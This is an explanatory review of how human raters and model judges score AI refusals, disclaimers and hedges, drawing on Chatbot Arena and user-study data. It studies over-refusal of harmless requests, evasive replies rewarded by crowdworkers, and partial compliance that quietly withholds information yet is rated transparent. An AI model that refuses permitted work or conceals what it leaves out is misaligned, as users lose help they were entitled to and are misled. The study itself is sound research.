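# How Human Raters and Model Judges Score Refusals, Hedging and Admitted Limitations

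## Refusals, caveats and admissions of uncertainty, and how responses are scored

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that produces text, which its developer has trained further to respond usefully to requests. In much of this further training, an evaluator, either a person or another language model, reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones.

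Most responses are plain answers, which an evaluator can compare for accuracy or clarity. Others decline the request, attach a warning to the answer or admit doubt, and the evaluator has to weigh these against plain answers too. Training pushes an assistant towards whatever its evaluators favour, so it will refuse less if they dislike refusals and express less doubt, justified or not, if they dislike doubt.

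### Kinds of response

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen and paracetamol together. An assistant could reply in any of these ways.

| Kind of response | Example reply | Reason for holding back | Does an answer follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | "Yes. Most adults can take both at the normal doses." | None | Yes |
| Ethical refusal | "I can't advise on combining medicines, because a mistake could harm you." | Safety | No |
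| Technical refusal | "I can't answer that, because I have no access to your medical records." | Missing data | No |
| Abstention | "I don't know whether those two are safe together." | Missing knowledge | No |
| Disclaimer | "I'm not a doctor and you should check with a pharmacist, but most adults can take both at the normal doses." | Safety, limits of expertise | Yes |
| Hedged answer | "I'm not sure, but I think most adults can take both." | Uncertainty | Yes, with less certainty |
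| Partial compliance | "The two drugs relieve pain in different ways, and whether a medicine suits someone depends on age and health." | None given | Only in general terms |

An ethical refusal declines the request for safety, legal or moral reasons, while a technical refusal declines because the model lacks the knowledge, data access or ability. Abstention means giving no answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer, so it overlaps with technical refusal. A disclaimer states a concern or limitation before giving at least a partial answer. A hedge, also called an epistemic marker of uncertainty, is wording that lowers the stated certainty of an answer. Partial compliance offers general information but leaves out the specific or actionable part, without openly refusing. An over-refusal declines a harmless request, so either refusal in the table would also be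 an over-refusal, because the painkiller question is harmless.

The last two columns show the most important differences, which are the reason a reply gives for holding back and whether any answer follows. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) bases its categories on the same two distinctions. Pasch hand-labelled 3,500 responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two language models and vote for the response they prefer. He trained a classifier on them, which agreed with his labels on 88% of the responses he had set aside for testing. Of nearly 100,000 Arena responses, the classifier labelled 87% as ordinary, 5.7% as technical disclaimers, 3.2% as technical refusals, 2.7% as ethical refusals and 1.2% as ethical disclaimers, which suggests that refusals are fairly rare in everyday use.

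Two of Pasch's labelling rules affect how to read his results. A refusal that offers an alternative ("I am happy to help with legal alternatives") still counts as a refusal, and a reply with both ethical and technical reasons counts as ethical. Oddly, his sample ethical refusal, a reply to a question about hacking a computer, is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request". It contains no reason, so the label must come from the question.

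Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classify such replies separately, as bare refusals. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. In 77% of cases the model replied without doing what the user asked. Of those replies, 70% gave ethical reasons, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% said the model was unable to help. None of the models hedged its refusals. Most of the bare refusals came from the older models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and two Llama 3.1 models gave none in 77% and 68% of theirs. Since the Arena responses that Pasch studied come from models of about that age or older, his "ethical refusals" probably include many that are short and unexplained. Users who vote against such replies may dislike the curtness as much as the refusal.

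Other researchers classify these responses differently. von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, divide refusals into those where the model cannot comply and those where it should not, and then into 16 finer categories. They note that earlier taxonomies had concentrated on the "should not" side. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, use "abstention" for nearly any response other than a plain answer, including refusals because of harm and cautious answers with a disclaimer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models abstain on unanswerable questions, counts "I am not sure" as an abstention. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, whose definition of partial compliance appears above, class it as a form of refusal. Li and colleagues use "partial compliance" for a response that provides a recognizable part of what the user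 asked for.

*AbstentionBench* could count the hedged reply about painkillers as an abstention, Wen and colleagues could count it as a partial abstention, and Pasch could count it as a technical disclaimer, a category illustrated with a reply that begins "I cannot predict the lineup for sure, but". Two studies of "abstention" can therefore count quite different replies.

### Votes, ratings and judges

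The basic unit of evidence is the pairwise preference, which *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes as a prompt, two responses and an annotation that selects the better one. Many datasets also allow ties. Researchers count how often each kind of response won, lost or tied. If hedged answers win 30 of 100 comparisons, lose 40 and tie 30, their win rate is 30% and their win/loss ratio, which leaves out ties, is 30/40, or 0.75.

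The ratio is useful because evaluators differ in how often they call a tie. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had two language models judge the same Arena pairs that users had voted on. In comparisons involving ordinary answers, users called a tie 31% of the time, GPT-4o 9% and Llama 3 70B 3%. An evaluator that seldom calls ties gives every kind of response more wins and more losses, so a higher win rate under GPT-4o than among users does not by itself mean that GPT-4o favours that kind of response. The ratio helps to check this, as does the gap between refusals and ordinary answers under the same evaluator. Pasch calls the gap in win rate the refusal penalty. It is large among Arena users, where ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons and ordinary answers won 36%.

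Arena votes come from people who wrote the question themselves and wanted something from the answer, whereas the developer tells paid raters what to look for. For the early and influential paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers built two datasets. For the first, they asked an assistant for help or advice and chose the more helpful response. For the second, they did red teaming, trying to provoke harmful output, and chose the more harmful response. A flat refusal will tend to do badly in the first dataset, but in the second it will usually be the less harmful response, which harmlessness training then favours.

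*Constitutional AI* (2022), which followed up that work, reports that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs. As a result, the assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Arena voters dislike refusals, but the same isn't true of people under all rating instructions.

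Zheng and colleagues paid 480 people to rate responses one at a time. They gave each participant a harmless or malicious motive for asking a question, and collected 3,840 ratings on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration. This design can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the request, which is hard to do with Arena data, but the participants were acting on assigned motives rather than their own. User behaviour is another kind of evidence. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) examines whether users send another message after a refusal, and notes that votes do not measure this.

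A model judge is a language model prompted to compare or score responses. In Pasch's set-up, the judge receives the user's prompt and two responses, but not the names of the models that wrote them, and either picks one response or returns a tie. This kind of judging is cheap and quick, and developers use it to rank models and, increasingly, to train them.

### From scores to behaviour

Training an assistant on people's preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps: training a language model that can follow instructions, collecting preferences and training a reward model on them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. It is usually a language model with a last layer that converts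 its internal state at the end of the response into the score.

The evaluators never supplied that number, only comparisons. The usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, the model assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

If the reward model gives the plain answer about painkillers a score of 1.5 and the ethical refusal −0.5, the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers the plain answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Adding ten to both scores would not change this prediction, since the formula uses only the difference between them. A refusal's score therefore measures how it compares with other responses the assistant might have written, not how good it is in itself.

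Fitting minimizes a loss, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's choice. In the example the loss is 0.13 if the evaluator chose the plain answer and 2.13 if the evaluator chose the refusal, and in the second case fitting pulls the two scores sharply together. Over many similar comparisons, the gap settles where the predicted and observed frequencies agree. If plain answers beat refusals nine times in ten, the gap is ln 9, about 2.2; if they beat hedged answers six times in ten, it is ln 1.5, about 0.4. A tie can be labelled 0.5, as in *RENEW* (2026), and this label favours equal scores. Developers may also discard weak preferences. The helpful-and-harmless datasets include a comparison only if the crowdworker's preference was stronger than the weakest available setting, which excludes cases of near indifference.

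In the last step, the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, which is often the assistant before this stage. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the standard form of this objective. In theory, the best assistant under it takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With a small β, even a score gap of 0.4 can make the assistant strongly favor the higher-scoring response, though the evaluators were split six to four. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), achieves a similar result from the preference pairs without a separate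 reward model.

Preference training can affect whether a model refuses or hedges. Lambert explains that instruction tuning teaches a model to predict the next word of good examples, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model which kinds to avoid. Von Recum and colleagues trace refusals to the instruction and preference data used in the later stage of training. They add that most of these datasets are proprietary, so little is known about how many refusals they contain.

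A weakness of preference labels is that they record only somebody's judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model fitted to such labels has no independent check on correctness, so it will score the confident wrong answer above the hedged one, and the assistant will learn to do the same in its responses.

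### When the evaluator is itself an assistant

Developers can replace some or all of the human labels with a model's, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, which made the method well known, a language model compares responses against a written list of principles, the "constitution", and its choices replace human judgements about harm. The later training steps stay the same, so the judge's preferences reach the new assistant just as a crowdworker's would. Model judges and reward models are also becoming harder to distinguish. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it, and Lambert's book treats these and model judges as the same thing.

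Model judges' earlier training is relevant to how they score refusals. Most are general-purpose assistants that have already been through harmlessness training, which uses preferences about harmful requests to teach a model to avoid harmful output, in part by refusing. The definition of harm in that training can be loose. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the researchers trained a model to give more harmful responses lower scores, and they let the red teamers decide what "harmful" meant.

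Pasch argues that a judge trained in this way, having learned when to refuse, will treat a refusal on ethical grounds as a sign of good conduct, while a user sees only an unanswered question. He calls the resulting leniency moderation bias, and his figures are consistent with this explanation. GPT-4o preferred ethical refusals in 31% of comparisons, while users preferred them in 8%. But he did not compare judges with and without harmlessness training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. It also gives little reason to expect leniency toward "I don't know" or "I'm not sure", which harmlessness training does not obviously teach a model to value.

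Do people and model judges score refusals, disclaimers, hedges and abstentions differently, and if so, which ones? If a developer trained one assistant on people's preferences and another on a model judge's, what would each learn about when to refuse and how confident to sound?

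## How people score refusals

Chatbot Arena votes are the largest body of evidence on how people react when an assistant declines a request. Pasch analysed them in January 2025, starting with 57,477 comparisons and keeping the 49,938 in which the user sent only one prompt. In longer conversations, users may rephrase a refused request or try to persuade the model, which makes it hard to tell what they were voting on.

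### Votes in Chatbot Arena

To find refusals, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "as an AI model". He found about 6,700 comparisons and, working alone, labelled the 3,500 responses in 1,750 of them by hand. As a check, he had GPT-4-turbo label the same responses, and its labels agreed with his at a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a review of 50 disagreements, his label was upheld in 49, though he does not mention an outside reviewer. The classifier's remaining mistakes probably make refusals look slightly better than they are, because wins by ordinary answers that it mistakes for refusals are counted as wins for refusals.

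| Kind of response | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Win/loss ratio | Won against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 1.09 | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 1.12 | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 0.77 | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 0.35 | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 0.16 | 4% |

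The last column is the fairest comparison, because the different kinds of response were not paired with the same mix of alternatives. A prompt that makes one model refuse often makes the other refuse too, and a user who gets two refusals has little reason to prefer either, which probably explains why refusals tie so often. When the other model gave an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal won only 4% of the time and a technical refusal 13%.

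Users mark down answers with disclaimers, though far less than refusals. Against ordinary answers, ethical disclaimers won 27% of the time and technical disclaimers 25%. When two ordinary answers are compared, each should win roughly 34% of the time, given a tie rate of about 31%. The penalty barely shows in the overall figures, where ethical disclaimers even did slightly better than ordinary answers, because disclaimers were often compared with outright refusals.

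Pasch ran a regression that controlled for which two models were competing, how long the responses were and how closely they matched the prompt, because weaker models might refuse more often and lose for other reasons. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. Ethical disclaimers lowered it by 7 points and technical disclaimers by 10.

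Ethical refusals did worse than technical ones, although users might have seen an ethical refusal as a sign of a responsible system and a technical one as a sign of an incompetent system. Pasch suggests that people accept "I have no access to live data" as an ordinary constraint but feel judged by a refusal on moral grounds. This is a guess, because his data contain votes without reasons, and differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap. A user who asks for today's gold price may get a technical refusal from one model and an out-of-date figure from the other, so the refusal has a fair chance of winning the vote. A user who asks for a crude joke will usually get one from whichever model doesn't refuse.

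Users were more tolerant of ethical refusals when the request was plainly objectionable. Pasch ran every prompt behind an ethical refusal through OpenAI's Moderation API, which flags violent, hateful, sexual or illegal content. It flagged 796 prompts and passed the other 1,859, or 70%, many of which concerned things like jokes or cheating in video games. Refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% of the time and lost 55%. Refusals of flagged prompts did better, winning 11% and losing 43%, but they still lost nearly four times as often as they won. Pasch also breaks the flagged prompts down by category and concludes that users accept refusals of illegal requests more readily than refusals of violent or sexual ones. That conclusion is doubtful because the rates for "illicit" and "illicit violent" prompts are identical in every column although the numbers of prompts differ, and so are the rates for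 "sexual" and "violence", which looks like a copying error.

Users also tended to prefer refusals that were more similar to the prompt and, when the refusal was ethical, longer. Pasch measured similarity by having a language model convert the prompt and response into lists of numbers and comparing them. A stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" scores low because it contains nothing from the request. Among ethical refusals, the win rate was 1.6 points higher with each additional standard deviation of similarity and 9 points higher with each additional standard deviation of length. Among technical refusals, it was 2.5 points higher with each additional standard deviation of similarity, and length made no clear difference.

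Making a typical refusal somewhat longer would probably gain a point or two, rather than the 9 points estimated for a refusal one standard deviation longer. The margin of error on that estimate is about five times the margin on similarity, which suggests that he measured the standard deviation across all responses, and that refusals vary in length much less than other responses do. Few refusals in the data can therefore have been a full standard deviation longer than the rest.

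### Wording, motive and blame

Zheng and colleagues kept the question the same and changed the response, to separate the effect of a refusal's wording from the effect of the request. They used GPT-4o to draft harmless-looking questions, each with a benign and a malicious motive, and kept those whose motives at least five of six human annotators could tell apart. The user study used twenty questions. One was how to make fire without matches, asked by either a camper learning survival skills or someone who may need to burn evidence of a crime.

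GPT-4o then wrote five responses to each question:

- a direct refusal, which declines without elaboration;
- an explained refusal, which gives the reason;
- a redirection, which declines but offers safer related information;
- partial compliance;
- full compliance.

Each of the 480 participants talked to four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot one question with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive. For some participants, the chatbots answered the benign questions in full and held back on the malicious ones, and for the others they did the reverse. Each participant saw each of the four ways of holding back once.

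The average ratings below are on scales from 1 to 7. Each is the rating for full compliance plus the effect that Zheng and colleagues estimated for that strategy.

| Response | Helpful | Satisfying | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.4 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Redirection | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
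| Explained refusal | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

Partial compliance did best of the four on every measure, though reward models tend to score it poorly. Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal raised frustration by 2.9 points and partial compliance raised it by 1.1, about 60% less. On a separate question about how disturbed people felt, the increases were 1.6 points for direct refusal and 0.3 for partial compliance.

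Partial compliance may succeed partly because it hides the refusal. The response is deliberately vague and never mentions that it is leaving anything out, and people are unlikely to resent a refusal they don't notice. Participants did notice some shortfall, rating partial compliance 1.3 points below a full answer for how far it met the request, compared with 4.2 points below for a direct refusal. But they rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reasons, which suggests that their transparency ratings partly reflected how pleasant the response was to deal with.

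By comparison, the assigned motive explained only about 2% of the variation in how helpful people found the responses and almost none of the variation in the other ratings. Whether a response matched participants' expectations explained far more, but this finding is less informative than it seems because the same people answered both questions moments apart.

Averaging over refused and answered questions can also hide an effect of motive, since a bad motive should make a refusal look better and a full answer look worse. A more detailed regression in the same paper shows signs of this. Added together, its coefficients imply that participants with a malicious motive rated a direct refusal about 1.1 points more ethically appropriate than participants with a benign motive did, and a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate.

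Zheng and colleagues read the same regression differently and conclude that malicious users take refusals worse than benign users do. But one of its variables, whether the chatbot refused the right request, is fully determined by the motive and the response. The regression cannot separate the effects of the three, so only sums of its coefficients have a clear meaning. For satisfaction, those sums also point away from the paper's conclusion, since people playing malicious users were about 0.7 points more satisfied with direct refusals than people playing benign users. Still, the response mattered more than the motive. Even people playing malicious users rated a full answer about 1.7 points more appropriate than a direct refusal.

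That preference is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers had screened every response for harmful content, and the questions include how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet. Refusing to explain vaccines looks strange whatever the user has in mind. The study therefore measures how people react when a chatbot declines a question that looks innocent, and they could react quite differently to the refusal of a plainly dangerous request. The researchers recruited all participants in the United States through the survey site Prolific, without balancing them by age or background. They could not check that participants stayed in role. Participants read one prepared response to each question and could not reply.

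The reason a refusal gives may matter, as well as whether it gives one. Li and colleagues argue that the reason determines who gets the blame. The blame falls on the model if the refusal cites inability, on the company if it cites the model's rules, and on the user if it calls the request harmful or wrong. On this reading, the 70% of refusals that gave ethical reasons put the blame on the user. For Claude Opus 4.6, 92% of refusals gave ethical reasons.

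Li and colleagues found little in the rest of the wording to soften the message. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0% and 4%. About 40% of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm contained a negative judgement of the request, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. However, 55% of all refusals offered to help with something else, and 39% supplied a safer alternative.

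Li and colleagues studied only the models' text, so they cannot say whether users feel blamed. The evidence from people is mixed. Arena users punished ethical refusals more than technical ones, as the argument about blame would predict. But participants in the controlled study preferred an explained refusal to a bare one on every measure, and the explanations typically pointed to possible harm. Perhaps people like a technical reason best, an ethical reason less and no reason least. Testing this would require refusing the same request with each kind of reason, which none of these studies did. The Arena votes also may not apply to current models, because they concern older refusals, which were more apologetic.

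### Raters who disagree

People who score the same pair of responses often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recovered each annotator's choices for two datasets originally published with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as divided if the annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. Annotators were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

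They then read samples of the pairs on which annotators disagreed to find out why, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In 20% of the MultiPref sample, both responses were refusals and annotators disagreed about which way of declining was better. Safety was a cause in 16%, and only 5% paired a refusal with a response that complied. The HelpSteer2 sample had no disagreements over two refusals or over safety, and 4% paired a refusal with a response that complied. The two datasets probably differ because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which consists of attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

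The samples were small, with 100 pairs from each dataset used to work out the categories and 50 more to test them, so 5% is only a few pairs. The percentages are shares of all disagreements, so they depend on how often a refusal was paired with an answer and don't measure how often annotators disagreed about those pairs. Still, the figures suggest that "people dislike refusals" leaves out a good deal of variation in which refusals people dislike. Training tends to erase that variation. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two responses about as far apart on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where annotators agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote.

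Refusals also seem to carry less weight in some of the data that developers train on. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public release of its crowdworkers' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which has 160,800 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing. They started with the text of the responses and then added explicit features one at a time. Their main measure was ROC-AUC, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that separates preferred from rejected responses perfectly. Their best model scored 0.74 from the text alone. Adding a feature for whether each response was a refusal raised this only to 0.76, whereas adding a toxicity score raised it to 0.80. Using both features together with length and similarity to the prompt raised it to 0.84.

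A refusal feature could add little even if the crowdworkers cared about refusals. A model that reads the text can already recognize most refusals. The dataset also mixes the two tasks, in which refusals tend to affect ratings in opposite directions, so strong preferences about refusals in each half could cancel out.

The evidence that people disagree with themselves is more troubling. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same response twice. In 136 of those pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers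 suggest that this person saw the reply as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A reader could easily waver in the same way over a cautious refusal.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technically worded request for a plan to do much the same thing.

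In PluriHarms, people rated requests, not refusals. But most people's view of a refusal must depend partly on how dangerous they think the request is, so phrasing that changes their judgement of harm should also change their view of the refusal. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, and that leaving out the least consistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be arithmetic, though, since someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 will look very consistent.

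### Whose judgement a rating records

Arena users almost never preferred an ethical refusal to an ordinary answer, but Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies in the harmlessness task. The most likely cause is the difference in instructions. The crowdworkers were looking for harm, while Arena users are asked only to choose the better response, which they usually take to mean the one more useful to them.

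The mix of prompts also differs, since the crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful output and most Arena users were not. Within the Arena, though, the mix makes only a modest difference. At the rates Pasch found, if the moderation tool had flagged every prompt behind an ethical refusal instead of 30% of them, the refusals would have won 11% of their comparisons instead of 8%. This calculation probably understates the effect, because deliberate attacks may be much nastier than the average flagged prompt, but the mix of prompts alone seems unlikely to turn a 4% win rate into a preference for evasion.

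The mix of prompts is not fixed either, because users decide what to ask and where to ask it. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled these decisions using votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They used a discrete choice model, which infers people's preferences from the options they pick. In their model, users choose whether to send a risky prompt and then which language model gives the best response, allowing for the chance that it refuses. Proprietary models gave better responses and held larger market shares, but they also refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that forcing every model to follow the same moderation policy could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models. Votes are therefore difficult to read as a measure of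 quality, because a model can gain votes on risky prompts by refusing less than its rivals, even if its answers are worse.

Scores may also depend on who the raters are. Arena users chose to spend time comparing chatbots, and Pasch warns that they may not represent users in general. Paid participants on Prolific are a different group, and researchers don't know from either how people in other countries or in particular jobs would respond. It is unclear how much the choice of raters matters by itself, since no study here gave the same responses and instructions to two different groups.

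A broader sample of users would still leave out people who are affected by an answer but did not ask for it. One question in the controlled study was how to recover deleted messages from a phone. The user with the benign motive wants to rescue a relative's family photos and messages, while the user with the malicious motive wants to expose someone else's private conversations. A helpful answer satisfies the user in both cases, so if votes like these are the only signal, the harm to the phone's owner is not counted, however many users vote. Raters instructed to look for harm can represent the owner to some extent, although the reactor ratings suggest that they may not do so very reliably.

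## How model judges and reward models score refusals

An Arena user who gets a refusal still needs an answer, while a model judge reads the refusal as an outsider. Pasch tested whether the two score refusals alike by having OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the same single-prompt comparisons that Arena users had voted on. His instructions to the judges followed a standard format introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

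He predicted that the judges would rate ethical refusals more favourably than users did. He made no prediction for technical refusals because research on model judges supports either outcome. Judges tend to favour impersonal wording, which should help a reply such as "I don't have access to real-time data", but they also tend to favour long, confident answers, which should hurt it.

### Two judges and the Arena's users

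The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of response won, lost and tied, in that order.

| Kind of response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30 / 39 / 31 | 43 / 48 / 9 | 44 / 53 / 3 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |
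| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often with GPT-4o as the judge as they did among users, and more than three times as often with Llama as the judge. Users ranked ethical refusals lowest, while both judges ranked technical refusals lowest.

Both judges still preferred ordinary answers to ethical refusals in most comparisons that did not end in a tie. Ethical refusals lost 50% of their comparisons under GPT-4o and 58% under Llama, far more than they won, while ordinary answers won slightly more than they lost. "Moderation bias" therefore means a smaller penalty for refusing.

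Pasch takes no position on who is right. Users may dislike a refusal that protects somebody. His example is services that children use, where a provider may have good reason to refuse more than its users would like.

### Counting the ties

The judges call fewer ties than users do, which inflates the win rates they give refusals in the table. Users called a tie in 41% of the comparisons that involved an ethical refusal, GPT-4o in 19% and Llama in 15%. If a judge picks one of two refusals where a user would have called a tie, refusals gain both a win and a loss, though the choice has nothing to do with whether refusing is better than answering.

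Other judges also tend to avoid ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-prompt queries, counting ties where both responses were poor. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner in 43% of the MultiPref pairs that most human annotators had called a tie. But in the 2023 paper on judging, judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical.

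The scoring method also affects how often a judge ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares scoring responses one at a time with choosing between two. With separate scores, 67% of pairs tied. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, a reference measure rated one response higher. When the judge compared the two responses directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of those pairs and agreed with the reference in 78.5%. So a judge that breaks a tie is often detecting a real difference in quality, but that difference may be unrelated to refusal.

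Researchers can leave ties out, as the win/loss ratio does, or count each tie as half a win for each side. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) tries both methods on Arena votes and warns that leaving ties out makes preferences look stronger, because ties are most common where the two models are closest in quality. The next table applies both methods to Pasch's figures.

| Refusals' share of wins | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
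|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical, all comparisons | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical, ties left out | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Ethical, ties as half a win | 29% | 41% | 35% |
| Technical, all comparisons | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical, ties left out | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Technical, ties as half a win | 35% | 34% | 29% |

Counting a tie as half a win suits this problem best. When two ethical refusals are compared, they share one win whether the evaluator calls a tie or picks a winner, so an evaluator's reluctance to call ties no longer affects the result. On this count, GPT-4o's leniency toward ethical refusals shrinks from 23 points to 12 and Llama's from 19 to 6. GPT-4o scores technical refusals about as users do and Llama scores them lower, although both judges looked more generous than users in the raw win rates.

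Under the half-win count, pairs of refusals pull every evaluator's figure towards 50%, which makes the evaluators look more alike than they are when they compare a refusal with an answer. A regression that accounts for the competing response can address this.

Like his earlier regression, Pasch's regression controls for a response's length and similarity to the prompt. It also controls for the type, length and similarity to the prompt of the competing response. The figures below are percentage-point changes in the chance of winning, compared with an ordinary answer.

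| Kind of response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | −32 | −12 | −23 |
| Technical refusal | −20 | −20 | −29 |
| Ethical disclaimer | −6 | −5 | −11 |
| Technical disclaimer | −9 | −6 | −12 |

The users' penalty for an ethical refusal is smaller here than the 37 points in his earlier study of the same votes, which used different controls. GPT-4o's penalty for an ethical refusal was 20 points smaller than users', and Llama's was 9 points smaller. For technical refusals, GPT-4o's penalty was the same as users' and Llama's was 9 points larger. Both judges' penalties for disclaimers differed from users' by less than 5 points, with GPT-4o slightly milder and Llama slightly harsher.

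These estimates still count a tie the same as a loss. Pasch also ran the regression on losses, so the effect can be recalculated with a tie counted as half a win, by adding half the fall in wins to half the rise in losses. On that measure, an ethical refusal lowers the score by 30 points with users, 9 with GPT-4o and 20 with Llama, and a technical refusal lowers it by 18, 19 and 27. Users therefore still penalize ethical refusals more than the judges do when ties are counted this way, though the raw win rates overstate the difference.

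### Pairs that divided people

Another test of a model judge appears at first to contradict this result. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge on pairs of responses that MultiPref's annotators had disagreed about, using only prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant one 68% of the time, chose the refusal 18% of the time and called a tie 13% of the time.

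Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark in which a model judge scores responses to real users' prompts. They picked the 50 prompts most likely to divide people, and for 21 of them at least one model complied and another refused. The judge scored the response that complied higher in all 21 cases. The researchers conclude that such benchmarks unfairly penalize developers who choose to have their models refuse whenever some people think they should.

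Both results can be right, because a judge could easily be stricter about refusals than paid annotators on contested pairs and more lenient than Arena users on typical ones. The first test included only pairs that annotators had disagreed about, so it left out the many pairs in which people agreed that the answer was better. People must have been closer to an even split than usual on the remaining pairs, so a judge that favours compliance by nearly four to one is harsher on refusals than they were. Arena users favour ordinary answers over ethical refusals by a far wider margin than that.

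In the same study, Zhang and colleagues examined which refusals judges prefer by taking pairs in which both responses refused and checking whether the judge chose the one with a given feature.

| Feature of the refusal | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to seek professional help | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| Proposes a solution | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Criticizes the request or the user's values | 65% | 25% | 10% |
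| States a complete inability to comply | 22% | 71% | 7% |

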